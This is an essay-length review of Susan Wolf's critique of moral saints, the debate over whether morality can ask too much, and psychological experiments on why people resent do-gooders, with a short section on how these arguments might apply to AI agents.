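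Disliking a saint's life is therefore not a reason to judge the saint's conduct wrong. Someone who would hate to live on rice and give away the rest of their income has learned something about that life, but not whether the giving is right. Wolf makes the same point about moral theories. Philosophers had argued against utilitarianism by describing a perfect utilitarian's flaws, and she replies that such flaws "need not reflect flaws in the intramoral content of the theory". Likewise, not wanting the honest critic of the novel as a friend is not a reason to judge the critic's honesty wrong.

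We can also make the reverse mistake. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. We can be glad the paintings exist and still think he wronged his family.

Sometimes disliking a person's life does point to a moral fault in it. A doctor who never sees his children because the clinic always needs him may be leading a barren life, and may also be wronging them. But if he is wronging them, his actions are not all as morally good as possible, so he isn't a saint by Wolf's definition.

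Wolf also considers a debunking argument against her own view, that saints may repel us because they expose our weaknesses. Psychologists later tested this idea in experiments on people who behave better than others. Wolf grants that this is part of the explanation. Our reluctance to give up things we enjoy may excuse us for not being saints, but it is no criticism of sainthood. However, she thinks some of the qualities a saint lacks are ones we *ought* to like. Groucho Marx's comedy and a great chef's cooking are real achievements, and people are right to admire them.

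This only partly answers the debunker. Wolf's argument no longer depends on discomfort around saints, but it still depends on the judgment that comedy and cooking are worth pursuing when the same effort could relieve suffering. People who enjoy comedy and good restaurants might be biased about that too. Wolf doesn't claim to have a theory that would settle the question, and she describes her position as "a healthy form of intuitionism".

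### Whether a saint has to maximize

Most of the replies argue that Wolf describes the saint badly. In *Saints* (1984), the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams points out that she gives three tests for sainthood as if they went together. Every act must be as good as possible, the person must be as morally worthy as possible, and the person's life must centre on the welfare of others. Someone who naps for half an hour when she could have been examining her conscience fails the first test, but few people would think worse of her character. Adams believes that much of what is unattractive in Wolf's saint comes from the assumption, which he calls "a fundamental error", that a perfect person has to maximize goodness in every act.

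In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) argues that a saint who always works out the best possible act and never does anything for pleasure would do less good than she could. The calculation takes time that could go into good works, and a life without pleasure will burn her out. Carbonell borrows a remedy from Peter Railton, whose "sophisticated" consequentialist tries to lead a life with the best results but doesn't calculate at every step. A sophisticated saint could play golf to stay sane, even when there are no donors to meet.

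Suppose a doctor who works 14 hours a day, with no time to play the oboe, treats 28 patients. If she works 12 hours and plays for two, she is fresher and treats 30. If she works 10 hours and plays for four, she treats 27. The sophisticated saint plays for two hours, while a doctor who loves music might play for four and treat three fewer patients a day. Railton's remedy allows the saint some music, but her patients' needs still determine how much. If an hour's walk refreshed her just as well, she ought to give up the oboe. Wolf had already granted that a utilitarian could allow herself some leisure on these terms, but objected that people can feel only weak and rather odd passions for things they hold so conditionally. Carbonell replies that the saint has to enjoy her leisure for its own sake or it won't refresh her. That may be true while she is playing, but she still ought to play only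 as much as is best for her patients.

Albert Schweitzer is a better example of a saint with an independent interest. He kept a piano at his mission in Africa, and Adams says he played it even before he realized that keeping up the skill would help him raise money. Adams admits that Schweitzer could probably have spent the time on something morally worthier. He recognizes that this disqualifies Schweitzer as a saint in Wolf's sense, but says it doesn't in the ordinary sense.

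### Real saints

The people usually called saints were rarely bland. Adams describes St Francis as eccentric and joyful, and says that many saints gave offence by being "very, very truthful instead of very, very nice". He explains the difference from Wolf's saint by their faith. Wolf's saint never has a free minute because he sees endless need and limited means, whereas Adams's saints trust in a divine goodness that is more than enough for every need, so they have time for things that don't have to be done. Adams also holds that God cares about more than morality, including beauty, and he sees no reason Bach could not have been a saint.

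Adams agrees with Wolf that morality, as she defines it, is too narrow to deserve a person's total devotion. From a religious point of view, he says, such devotion would be idolatry. But his alternative requires belief in God, so people without that belief still face Wolf's problem.

Carbonell offers a secular example, the doctor and anthropologist Paul Farmer, whose organization Partners in Health ran clinics for some of the world's poorest patients. According to Tracy Kidder's book *Mountains Beyond Mountains* (2003), Farmer took no salary, slept at most four hours a night and packed three shirts for a two-week trip, which left room for things his patients wanted delivered to relatives. He was also funny, and often sarcastic. When a Haitian patient paid him with unpasteurized milk in a dirty bottle, he thanked her warmly in Creole, then told Kidder in English, "I can't wait to drink it".

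Farmer was patient with sick people and impatient with officials, and Carbonell uses this to pose a dilemma for Wolf. If saints are patient and charitable only when the situation calls for it, these virtues don't make them bland. If they are patient and charitable with everybody, they will trust the wrong people and put up with harmful policies, and so do less good than they could.

It is less clear that Farmer was a saint by Wolf's definition. He once wrapped a six-pack of beer and took it to a homeless alcoholic patient on Christmas Day, which was kind but probably not the best possible use of his time. Carbonell concedes that nobody as interesting as Farmer would qualify if Wolf meant someone who responds to nonmoral reasons only when they don't conflict with moral ones. Carbonell answers that a saint has to be a recognizable human being, and that we should rule out ideals that would turn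 people into androids. This is reasonable in a debate about how people should live, but it leaves open whether Wolf's complaints apply to an AI.

Famous saints are also a biased sample. Francis and Gandhi attracted followers partly because they were charismatic, and a dull person who quietly gave everything away would probably not have a biographer. We can learn from these examples that saints can be good company, but not how many are. Opinions differ even about the famous ones. Adams names Gandhi as a saint who drew people to him, while Wolf quotes George Orwell's essay on Gandhi, which calls sainthood "a thing that human beings must avoid". Carbonell notes that Kidder and others often felt guilty in Farmer's company, though they still sought it out.

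### Caring about morality and caring about the sick

Carbonell offers an explanation for why Wolf's portrait seems plausible anyway. A person can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be (*de dicto* motivation), or can want particular things that are in fact right, such as curing tuberculosis (*de re* motivation). If a stranger told you his great passion in life was "morality", you might find him a little cold. "Healing the sick" would be a much more likeable answer. Carbonell thinks Wolf's saint is so irritating largely because he cares about morality in the abstract.

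Caring about morality in the abstract isn't always a fault. Someone fighting voter intimidation may need to see it as an injustice to understand what is wrong with it. Carbonell thinks such caring becomes a fault when concern for being moral replaces concern for the people in need.

Liam Ryan, in *Hip to Be Square* (2023), connects this distinction with Wolf's two types. The Loving Saint wants to help people, and the Rational Saint wants to do whatever duty requires. Ryan borrows an example from Brian McElwee in which a moral theory requires its followers to spend Saturday afternoon assaulting strangers. The Loving Saint would refuse, but the Rational Saint might obey. Ryan concludes that Wolf should have criticized the two types separately. If they can't be told apart, because a volunteer at a homeless shelter may act from both love and duty, the distinction adds nothing to her argument.

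This is partly unfair to Wolf, who does criticize the two types separately, accusing one of blindness and the other of self-hatred. Also, a Rational Saint who assaulted strangers would not be acting as well as possible, so he would not be a saint. But Ryan's volunteer is still a problem for her. Someone who enjoys the evening at the shelter but is sorry to miss the theatre is neither blind to what the theatre offers nor obviously full of self-hatred.

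Ryan also thinks Wolf gives too much weight to nonmoral values and never says clearly which values these are. To Ryan, a life spent travelling, housing the homeless and telling jokes to patients sounds full, and more interesting than one spent perfecting the oboe. Saints may also be good for the rest of us even if we don't want to be saints. For example, a train passenger who sees a stranger give $20 to a beggar may be moved to give $10. Wolf could accept this, because you can be glad that your own friends and family aren't saints and still be glad that some other people are.

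### How much of the dislike is about saints

The definition of a moral saint doesn't require blandness or self-righteousness, and Farmer and Francis had neither, so these traits seem to come from imagining the saint badly. Carbonell suggests that people associate strong moral commitment with fanatics and goody-goodies because the two often appear together. Most people have met more goody-goodies than saints, so their reaction may be accurate about the moralizers they know but wrong about someone like Farmer.

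Wolf's points about time and conditional attachment are harder to dismiss, because they apply to anyone who makes every act as good as possible, however charming. Farmer came close enough to feel the effect. He had jokes and friends but very little time to himself, and by Carbonell's account he had far fewer hobbies than Wolf thinks a full life needs. Carbonell thinks he flourished anyway because his work was so absorbing, though others may reasonably doubt that they would flourish living that way.

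These doubts are about whether to live like Farmer, so they don't count against what he did. He would hike for hours to visit a single patient at home. Someone who hears this and thinks "I couldn't live like that" may well be right. To conclude that he *shouldn't* have gone, they would need a different kind of reason, such as evidence that he could have saved more lives by staying at the clinic.

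## From 2007: are intuitions that morality asks too much reliable?

Paul Farmer hiked for hours to visit a single patient, but few people would say that he had a duty to. Philosophers call acts that are good but go beyond duty supererogatory. In a 1972 essay about famine, the philosopher Peter Singer made an argument which implies that very few acts are supererogatory.

Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. Wading in will muddy your clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that you have to do it. Singer explains this with a principle of sacrifice: if you can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do so. The principle applies no matter how far away the victim is or how many other people could help, so it covers famines too. People with money to spare should therefore keep giving until another gift would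 cause them about as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer also offers a weaker principle that only requires people to give up things with no moral significance, but even that would rule out most luxuries.

### The demandingness objection

Many critics reply that this can't be right because it asks too much. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the Demandingness Objection*, sets out the reasoning in two premises and a conclusion:

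1. The moral view demands too much of us.
2. If a moral view demands too much of us, it is mistaken.
3. Therefore, the view is mistaken.

If "too much" means "more than morality really requires", nobody can deny the second premise. The dispute is then over whether the view demands too much, and critics usually rely on intuition to show that it does. Their main target is act consequentialism, which makes it wrong to do anything less than the best.

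Harriet Tubman's life shows why the objection that morality asks too much is appealing. After escaping from slavery in Maryland, she went back 13 to 19 times and rescued 70 to 300 people, despite seizures from a childhood head injury and rewards for her capture. She could probably have made one more trip. If anything less than the best is wrong, she did wrong by not making it. The philosopher David Sobel, who tells her story in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, calls this criticism of her outrageous, though he doubts that the objection works.

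One obvious repair is Samuel Scheffler's proposal that each person may multiply their own interests by some number and then do whatever comes out best on the new total. In Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. Joe could live a decent but reduced life with the other. Suppose Joe loses 10 by giving up the kidney and Sally loses 100 by going without it. Joe has to give if their interests count equally, but if he may count his own 12 times over, his loss becomes 120 and he may refuse.

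Shelly Kagan, a defender of demanding morality, objected that this permission goes too far. A nephew who would gain 10 from his rich uncle's death could also count that gain as 120, so he would be allowed to kill the uncle, who loses only 100. Hardly anyone wants to allow that. Most people think that Joe may let Sally die but that the nephew may not kill, although the numbers are the same. Something other than how much the agent stands to lose must explain the difference.

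### Sally's complaint

Sobel takes this further by looking at the kidney case from Sally's side. Critics say consequentialism is too demanding on Joe because it requires him to give up a kidney. But a theory that lets Joe refuse also lets Sally die. Judged by the size of the loss alone, she has the better complaint, yet nobody makes the demandingness objection on her behalf.

To object only on Joe's behalf, critics have to assume that a burden a theory *requires* someone to bear matters more than an equal burden it *permits* to fall on someone else. Consequentialists deny this. So the critics have already rejected consequentialism before they measure its demands, and the objection can't be their reason for rejecting it. Sobel concludes that "we should reject Consequentialism independently of the Objection or not at all".

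He considers several ways to rescue the objection. One is to say that the total burden over a lifetime is too great. But if everyone complied, the average person would do at least as well under consequentialism as under any rival theory, because it aims at the best total. Critics can avoid this result by counting only the burdens of complying, but then they again leave out what happens to people whom nobody helps. Another is to say that the demands never let up, and people need occasional breaks from morality. But those who go without help usually keep suffering during those breaks. A third is to make the largest burden on any one person as small as possible, but in the kidney case Sally bears the largest burden.

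Sobel's later article raises another problem with counting only the burdens that people must impose on themselves. By that measure, a morality would become less demanding if it stopped asking people to donate kidneys and instead told them to take each other's by force. That morality would be worse, so this can't be a good measure of what is wrong with a theory.

Fiona Woollard, who discusses several such cases in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, singles out the burdens on the agent because morality should be something we can reasonably expect people to choose to follow, and people choose as agents. Sobel replies with the case of someone who will die unless she steals a kidney. Nobody thinks the ban on stealing asks too much of her. To explain why, we need the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that idea would count against consequentialism even without the demandingness objection.

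Ordinary morality can demand great sacrifices too. In *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, York (2024) describes villagers who take turns keeping watch at night. The guard has agreed to blow a horn if attackers come, although the sound will draw them to her. York thinks she has to blow it even if she will die, and even in a world where attacks come every few nights. If so, no fixed level of sacrifice cancels a duty, and a critic has to argue that the reasons for a particular sacrifice aren't good enough.

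I think Sobel is right about the structure of the objection. But his argument does not show that the intuition is wrong, and he accepts that it may be a sign of a real problem with consequentialism. People who feel that Joe may keep his kidney might be noticing that his body is his own, or that letting someone die differs from killing. If so, they are right about Joe, and their only mistake is thinking that the size of the sacrifice explains why he may keep it.

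### McElwee's defence

*Care and demandingness*, an online essay, points out that it makes little sense to object to a claim about facts or prudence because it demands too much. For example, a diagnosis is no less likely to be correct because the treatment would be gruelling. People who raise this objection against moral claims therefore need to explain what is special about moral obligation.

In *Demandingness objections in ethics*, McElwee offers an explanation that separates how a theory ranks actions from what it requires. We can agree that donating the kidney is the best thing Joe could do and still deny that he has to do it. If a theory that ranks actions by their consequences sets a moderate standard for what people must do, it is no more open to the objection that it demands too much than any other theory. In *Impartial reasons, moral demands*, McElwee even defends a framework in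 which all reasons for action are impartial but the demands are not excessive.

McElwee looks for the right standard partly in attitudes such as blame and resentment, and partly in how altruistic people typically are. Most of us would be appalled by someone who let a child drown to keep his trousers clean, but few of us would blame a man for keeping both kidneys. The focus on blame also explains why McElwee counts only burdens on agents. It makes sense to ask whether Joe would deserve blame, because he has a decision to make and Sally does not, however much she stands to lose.

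McElwee's account is a better defence than appealing to the size of the sacrifice, but it may not contradict Sobel much. Stephen Darwall had already suggested that the objection is about what people can reasonably demand of one another, and Sobel finds that this fits his thesis, because the objection then depends on a view about obligation.

McElwee's standard also depends on the people who set it. Typical altruism among Maryland slaveholders was a terrible guide to what they owed the people they enslaved, and their neighbours' failure to blame them didn't show that they had met those obligations. McElwee could answer that blame is only one consideration. But if blame and ordinary motivation can both be badly wrong, we need to know whether they are also wrong about Singer's demands.

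### Debunking the intuition

Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, thinks that Sobel's argument leads to a stalemate. The consequentialist asks the critic to justify the distinction between required and permitted costs, and the critic can answer that it is too obvious to need a justification. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules with the best consequences, starts from convictions that he thinks have "independent credibility". Kagan forbids "dangling distinctions", which nobody can support with a further reason. Hooker's method allows the critic's answer but Kagan's doesn't, so each side begs the question by assuming the method that suits it.

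Tedesco tries to resolve the impasse with neuroscience. Brain-imaging studies of the tram cases led Joshua Greene and others to conclude that people refuse to push the man mainly because the thought of it engages their emotions. Tedesco infers that intuitions may be little more than "evolutionary residue" and that we should therefore ask for reasons before relying on them.

This doesn't settle much. The studies are about pushing a man off a bridge, which is very different from letting Joe keep his kidney. Our horror at letting a child drown in front of us presumably has an evolutionary history too, so if such a history is grounds for doubt, Singer can't rely on his pond example either.

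Braddock offers a narrower, "local" sceptical argument that applies only to intuitions about demandingness. If unreliable processes produce these intuitions, the intuitions can't support the premise that a moral view demands too much. He adds that arguments of the same form may work in other areas of philosophy. A sceptical argument about demandingness needs a cause that would produce the intuition whether or not the demand was excessive, and philosophers have suggested several.

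One suggestion, which Sobel mentions but doesn't rely on, is that the intuition is disguised self-interest. Following Singer's principle would cost comfortable people money, so they have a motive to find it unreasonable. Another suggestion, from Sobel's later article, is that even poor people may have absorbed the idea that the privileged matter more. York suggests that people in rich, safe countries may be used to thinking of ordinary morality as undemanding, though in a war or a famine merely keeping one's children safe can require extreme sacrifices. Hare would presumably add that upbringing shapes the intuition, since parents teach principles that ordinary people can live by.

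Not all of these causes support an argument as narrow as Braddock's. Upbringing shapes nearly every moral judgment, including the one about the pond, so an argument from upbringing would debunk too much. Self-interest affects fewer judgments. It could easily lead people to say that Singer asks too much, but it doesn't explain why they think they must ruin their clothes to save a stranger's child. Nor does it fully explain why they excuse Joe, since their own kidneys aren't at stake, though they may be protecting a rule they expect to need one day.

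Even a successful debunking argument would only remove a reason to reject Singer's principle. Showing that the principle is true would still require a separate argument.

### Whether people have the intuition

Braddock and his opponents assume that people find such demands unreasonable. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, tested this assumption in two experiments. In the first, 143 students and staff at a German university each read one of four stories in which doing the most good meant giving up something for oneself. In one story, a newly qualified civil engineer can go to Africa to build an orphanage, which nobody else will build, or take a job with a friend. Each participant read four versions of their story. The engineer's job with the friend was either ordinary or very lucrative, and in half of the versions it was also the engineer's dream job. After each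 version, participants said what they would do, what was "overall" the thing to do, and what morality demanded.

As the sacrifice grew, fewer people favoured making it. But even in the hardest versions, fewer than half on average favoured the self-interested option. The highest figure was 63%, for a story about giving a large inheritance to charity instead of buying a house. Nearly half of those who rejected the sacrifice in the hardest versions also said morality demanded it. Bruder and Tanyi think only people who reject the sacrifice *and* deny that morality demands it clearly support the objection. Fewer than 28% did both.

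The second experiment used real money because it is easy to be generous in a story. Its 357 participants divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choice of one person picked at random. To make the money harder to give up, the researchers had some participants list ways to spend it, and led some to believe they had earned it by guessing the number of dots in a set of pictures. On average, participants thought that morality allowed them to keep about €26. Those given both treatments thought it reasonable to keep a little under €60, and said they would keep €67.50.

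Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, then ran a larger study with 1,001 people who roughly matched the German adult population in gender, age and schooling. The eight new stories included one about giving your jacket to a freezing homeless person. They dropped two stories because few participants objected to the sacrifice, which can only have strengthened the apparent support for the objection that morality asks too much. In the hardest versions of the other six, fewer than 55% on average saw more reason to refuse, and fewer than 29% also denied that morality demanded the sacrifice. Since other studies of intuitions have often found about 90% agreement, Tanyi and Bruder doubt that the intuition is widespread.

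People with the least schooling refused slightly more often than the rest (44.9% versus about 40%). We might expect the opposite if the intuition were mainly a way for the privileged to defend what they have. But schooling is only a rough measure of wealth, and the same gift is a bigger sacrifice for people who have less.

The larger study may have undercounted people who had the intuition, because participants had to say whether morality demanded keeping the jacket or giving it away. People who thought that giving it away was good but not required could not answer "neither", so many of them may have chosen the more generous option. The researchers would then have counted them as thinking that morality demanded it. The stories also involved only one sacrifice, whereas someone who follows Singer's principle has to consider the next homeless person as well.

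These answers may also not have been intuitions. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* lists seven features of a moral intuition, such as being spontaneous and stable. An ordinary questionnaire doesn't check for these features.

Still, the results make it hard to claim that nearly everyone finds such sacrifices unreasonable. They also suggest that many people think morality can require things that people don't, all things considered, have to do. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* defends a view like this, in which morality is only one of several sources of guidance and we should expect that people often won't follow it. Wolf held a similar view about saints. On this view, people who judge that a sacrifice is too much to ask may be right about how to live but wrong about what morality requires.

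### Agents for whom compliance is cheap

Philosophers who object that a moral theory asks too much normally have human beings in mind. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* distinguishes four versions of this complaint. A theory might ask for more than people are morally required to do, more than they have decisive reason to do, more than they can bring themselves to do, or more than they can know and calculate. The last two complaints don't apply to an agent with perfect self-control and knowledge. Whether the first two apply depends on what makes a demand excessive.

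Suppose the limit on what morality requires depends on how much the agent would lose. Practical Ethics' *how morality might ask less of scrooges and more of kinder folks* (2015) describes a Scrooge who suffers badly if he gives away a few pennies, and a Teresa who would have to become nearly penniless to suffer as much. If well-being is what counts, Scrooge may be morally required to give far less money than Teresa. An agent that loses nothing by giving would have no such limit. Scheffler's multiplier has the same implication. If Joe lost only 5 by donating, his weighted loss would be 60, which is less than Sally's 100, and he would have to give. If he lost nothing, his weighted loss would be zero whatever the multiplier, and he would still have to give.

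Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, applies this reasoning to machines. Williams and Wolf complained that utilitarianism asks people to set aside the projects that make their lives their own. Grau finds this complaint powerful when the agents are human, but doubts that it matters much for a robot whose designers gave it no such projects. He suggests that it might even be wrong to build a robot with commitments of its own and then make it sacrifice them. He also worries about what utilitarian robots might do to people. If a robot doctor kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others, it does something terrible to that patient, even if the robot itself sacrifices nothing.

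A morally ideal agent may still lose a lot by doing what morality requires. Tubman was far braver and more committed than most people, and she died nearly penniless. An impartial agent may suffer as much as anyone else but refuse to give its own suffering extra weight. So we have to know what a particular agent would lose before we can set aside the objection that morality asks too much. This is difficult to know for AI systems, because people disagree about whether they have any well-being to lose.

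In Darwall's version of the objection, a demand is instead excessive when it goes beyond what others may claim from the agent. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, also argues that welfare costs are not a good objection to a moral theory. In an earlier version (2015), he calls them "a red herring" and suggests that utilitarianism is demanding because it holds people responsible for so much, including harms they merely fail to prevent.

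Limits of this kind might apply even when compliance requires little sacrifice. Imagine a nurse who grew up believing that her own wishes don't matter and who truly doesn't mind working nights. If her colleagues give her every night shift, many people would object on her behalf, which suggests that the colleagues are claiming more than they are entitled to. But she also loses sleep, daylight and time with friends, even if she doesn't mind, so those losses could still explain the objection. If the hospital gave every night shift to a machine that needed no rest and had no other life, there would be much less to object to.

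We can test Joe's case in the same way. Suppose he could grow a new kidney overnight without pain or risk. Most people would presumably think he ought to give one to Sally, and would blame him if he refused. Many would still say she may not have it cut out of him while he sleeps. Removing the burden on Joe seems to remove most of the limit on his duty to give, but not the limit on what others may take from him.

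It is unclear how much McElwee's standard requires of an agent with boundless goodwill, because the standard depends partly on how altruistic agents typically are. If we use typical human altruism for every agent, this one owes no more than we do, and anything further it does is supererogatory. But if each kind of agent has its own standard, a more generous kind owes more.

On any of these readings, the objection is about what an agent *has* to do, so it gives no reason to think that an idealized agent does wrong by giving away everything. The objection is much more relevant when such an agent tells other people how to live. An AI system might lose nothing by working through the night for strangers, but if it advises a user to give away everything beyond a bare living, the user has to live on what is left.

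## From 2008: experiments on the dislike of people who behave better

Wolf allowed that saints may repel us partly because they expose our own weaknesses. Since 2008, psychologists have tested this idea by studying reactions to much less saintly people, such as vegetarians and students who refuse an experimenter's task. They use the term do-gooder derogation for rating someone lower because that person behaved better than others for moral reasons. The experiments can show whether people judge the same conduct differently after behaving less well themselves, but not whether a saint's life is a good one.

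### Refusing to name a suspect

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reported four studies, three of which used a detective task. The participant reads about three burglary suspects. Two are white, and the third is a black man with a criminal record and no alibi, so most people pick him as the culprit. The participant then sees a form that another participant has supposedly filled in. On some forms this person also picked the black man, and on others they refused to choose, calling the task biased and offensive.

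Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a detailed review of these studies, reports the average ratings from the second study, which had 49 participants. People who had accused the black suspect gave 0.50 to someone who had done the same and −0.67 to the refuser. Observers, who rated the form before trying the task, rated the refuser higher, at 0.98, than the accuser, at 0.12. Neither gap was statistically significant by itself, so chance could fairly easily have produced either one, but the difference between the two patterns was significant (p = .04).

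The dislike was clearer in the third study, with 117 men. Those who had done the task rated the accuser 1.63 and the refuser 0.53, while observers had no clear preference. The pattern also appeared in the first study, in which some of the 60 participants made a speech against their own opinions. Those who made the speech preferred someone who had gone along with the request to someone who had refused on principle, while observers preferred the refuser.

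The men in the third study who had accused the black suspect tended to think that the refuser would reject them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their dislike. Another possible explanation is that they thought it unfair to call their choice racist, because the evidence in the file they had just studied pointed to one man.

The fourth study, with 79 participants, helps separate wounded pride from honest disagreement. Before seeing the refuser's form, some participants spent eight minutes on a self-affirmation task, writing about a recent experience in which they had shown a quality they valued and felt good about themselves. Others listed what they had eaten. The self-affirmation group liked the refuser much more than the food listers did, by about 1.3 standard deviations. The task gave them no new information about the burglary, so the food listers' dislike can't have been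 only a disagreement about the evidence.

### A failed replication

Other researchers failed to reproduce this result. The Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 psychology experiments, reran the fourth study online. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports that 20 of the 75 participants saw an accuser's form, 28 saw a refuser's, and 27 saw a refuser's after the self-affirmation task. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = .147). Without self-affirmation, people still rated the refuser lower than the accuser (0.27 against 0.98), but that gap wasn't significant either (p = .097).

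Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, argues that this replication was not a fair test. The median essay was 29 words long, compared with 112 in the original, so most people had probably rushed it. The refuser was also supposed to be the participant's peer, but the median age gap between them was 15 years. Monin made a similar complaint about the short online essay and said nobody had consulted him about the design.

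These are good reasons not to count the replication as a refutation, but they don't make the original evidence stronger. Replication Index notes that the original results cluster suspiciously close to the threshold for significance, which can happen when researchers try several analyses and report only the ones that give significant results. It still says that a replication with about 100 participants could well find the basic dislike of refusers. The effect of self-affirmation on that dislike is much less certain.

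### What meat-eaters expect vegetarians to think

The refuser in the detective task was invented, and the task may have made people uncomfortable. Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, avoided both problems by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians. They suggest that moral reasons for not eating meat bother meat-eaters because moral reasons apply to everyone. If I say I don't eat meat because eating it is wrong, I imply that you shouldn't eat it either.

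In Minson and Monin's first study, 47 students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Of these students, 47% wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The full list was more positive than this figure suggests, since "healthy" came up 11 times and other students wrote "brave", "caring" and "animal-lovers". The students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points above other people. The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −.52).

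The second study tested whether expecting criticism causes the dislike. In it, 255 meat-eating students rated vegetarians on ten traits. Some first answered questions about how vegetarians would judge them, and the rest answered those questions after the ratings. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are worse, the average rating was 3.79 among those who imagined the criticism first and 3.62 among the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint. Two of the ten traits were being judgmental and conceited, so some participants may have reported what they had just been asked to imagine.

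Minson and Monin also found, unexpectedly, that the group that was harsher on vegetarians was slightly less supportive of eating meat (4.92 against 5.15 on another seven-point scale, only marginally significant). If the effect is real, people can find a moral criticism persuasive and still think worse of the people they expect it from.

### The same act for two reasons

The best evidence that the judge's position matters comes from an experiment in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018). The researchers told participants about grocery stores that sell food without packaging. They asked half of them to sign an online petition for more such stores and share it on social media, which was enough trouble that 84% of them declined. Everyone then read a post by a fictitious student, Tim, who had signed. In some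 versions he signed to help the environment, and in others to save money.

The analysis included 214 people and left out anyone who had agreed to sign. These are the average ratings of Tim, out of 7:

| | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Reader had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Reader had not been asked | 5.65 | 4.98 |

Tim did the same thing in every version. His moral motive lowered his rating by 0.67 points among readers who had turned down the petition and raised it by 0.67 points among everyone else. Readers who had declined were also less satisfied with themselves after reading about Tim acting for the environment than after reading about him acting to save money. Readers who had never been asked felt equally good about themselves after both versions, which fits the idea that the dislike protects a person's self-image.

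Excluding those who signed removed some of the people most likely to admire Tim, but only from the top row. This can't explain much of the contrast, because even if the 16% who signed had all given the green Tim a perfect 7, the average would have risen only from 4.41 to about 4.8.

*Do-gooder derogation in children* (Tasimi, Dominguez and Wynn, 2015) mentions a similar result with meat. People asked to taste some were more likely to dislike a person who refused for moral reasons than one who refused for other reasons. Both experiments keep the unusual behaviour the same and change only the reason for it, so a general dislike of odd behaviour can't explain the difference.

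### Paying to punish generosity

Participants in these studies lost nothing by disliking someone, but economists have found that people will also pay to punish others for being generous. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in anonymous groups of four. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one gives everything and the others give nothing, that player ends with 8 and the other three with 28.

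After each round, players could spend a token to take three from someone else. Many punished those who gave little, but some also punished players who gave as much as they did or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, and in some cities people punished the generous as harshly as the stingy. It was more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. Cities with more antisocial punishment also cooperated less. Average contributions ranged from 90% of the tokens in the most cooperative city to 29% in the least.

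Some of this punishment was probably revenge. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a stingy player could guess it was one of the generous ones, and antisocial punishment rose after a player had been punished. Mistakes and tiredness may contribute too. Players in *The cost of noise* spent about twice as much on antisocial punishment when the game had a lot of randomness. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found more of it in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* when players had to memorize long numbers, though memorizing them didn't affect how much players punished free-riders. So we can't treat every fine on a generous player as a sign of resentment.

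Most punishment also goes to less cooperative players, as one would expect. The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* puts the most cooperative players' share at about 20%.

### Making everyone else look bad

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, found that people may also want to get rid of a generous member. According to Washington State University's WSU News, psychology students each played in a group of five whose other four members were fictitious. They could keep points or give them up in exchange for meal vouchers, and giving up points improved the group's chance of a cash reward. One fictitious member gave up a lot of points and took few vouchers, which benefited everyone. Most participants said they wouldn't want to work with this person again.

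Two follow-up studies reproduced the finding and showed that participants weren't rejecting the unselfish member for seeming confused or unpredictable. A fourth study looked at participants' reasons. Some thought the member set an undesirable standard for the rest of the group, others saw that member as a rule-breaker, and a few suspected ulterior motives.

Someone who feels no guilt may still resent a colleague who works every weekend, because they worry that the boss may start to expect it of everyone. In *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested this by varying how much players could gain from looking good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *"You're Making Us Look Bad!" Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished*, groups of four played five rounds of a game much like Herrmann's. In half of the groups, an observer watched each round and then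 chose one player for a second game, in which that player could earn more money.

Players punished generosity more when they were competing for the observer's choice. Donations rose over the five rounds in the groups without an observer, but not in the competitive groups. Differences in donations, in ordinary punishment of free-riders or in understanding of the game didn't explain the result. This is good evidence that some punishment of generous people is a tactic. A player who can't afford to match a big donor can instead pay a dollar to discourage that donor.

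Not every study finds that groups reject their most generous members. Kim (2019), in *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma*, cites earlier work in which people preferred members who exceeded the norm to those who fell short of it. Kim suggests that the results depend on the group's task.

### Breaking the norm and hiding a motive

Parks and Stone's participants often complained about rule-breaking, but people don't always know why they dislike someone. Tasimi and colleagues tested the rule-breaking explanation on 128 children aged 8 to 10. In the first experiment, 64 children each got six stickers and saw pictures of two other children. One had given five of his six stickers to a boy who had none, and the other had given one. When the researchers asked whom they wanted as a friend, 30 of 32 children chose the generous one.

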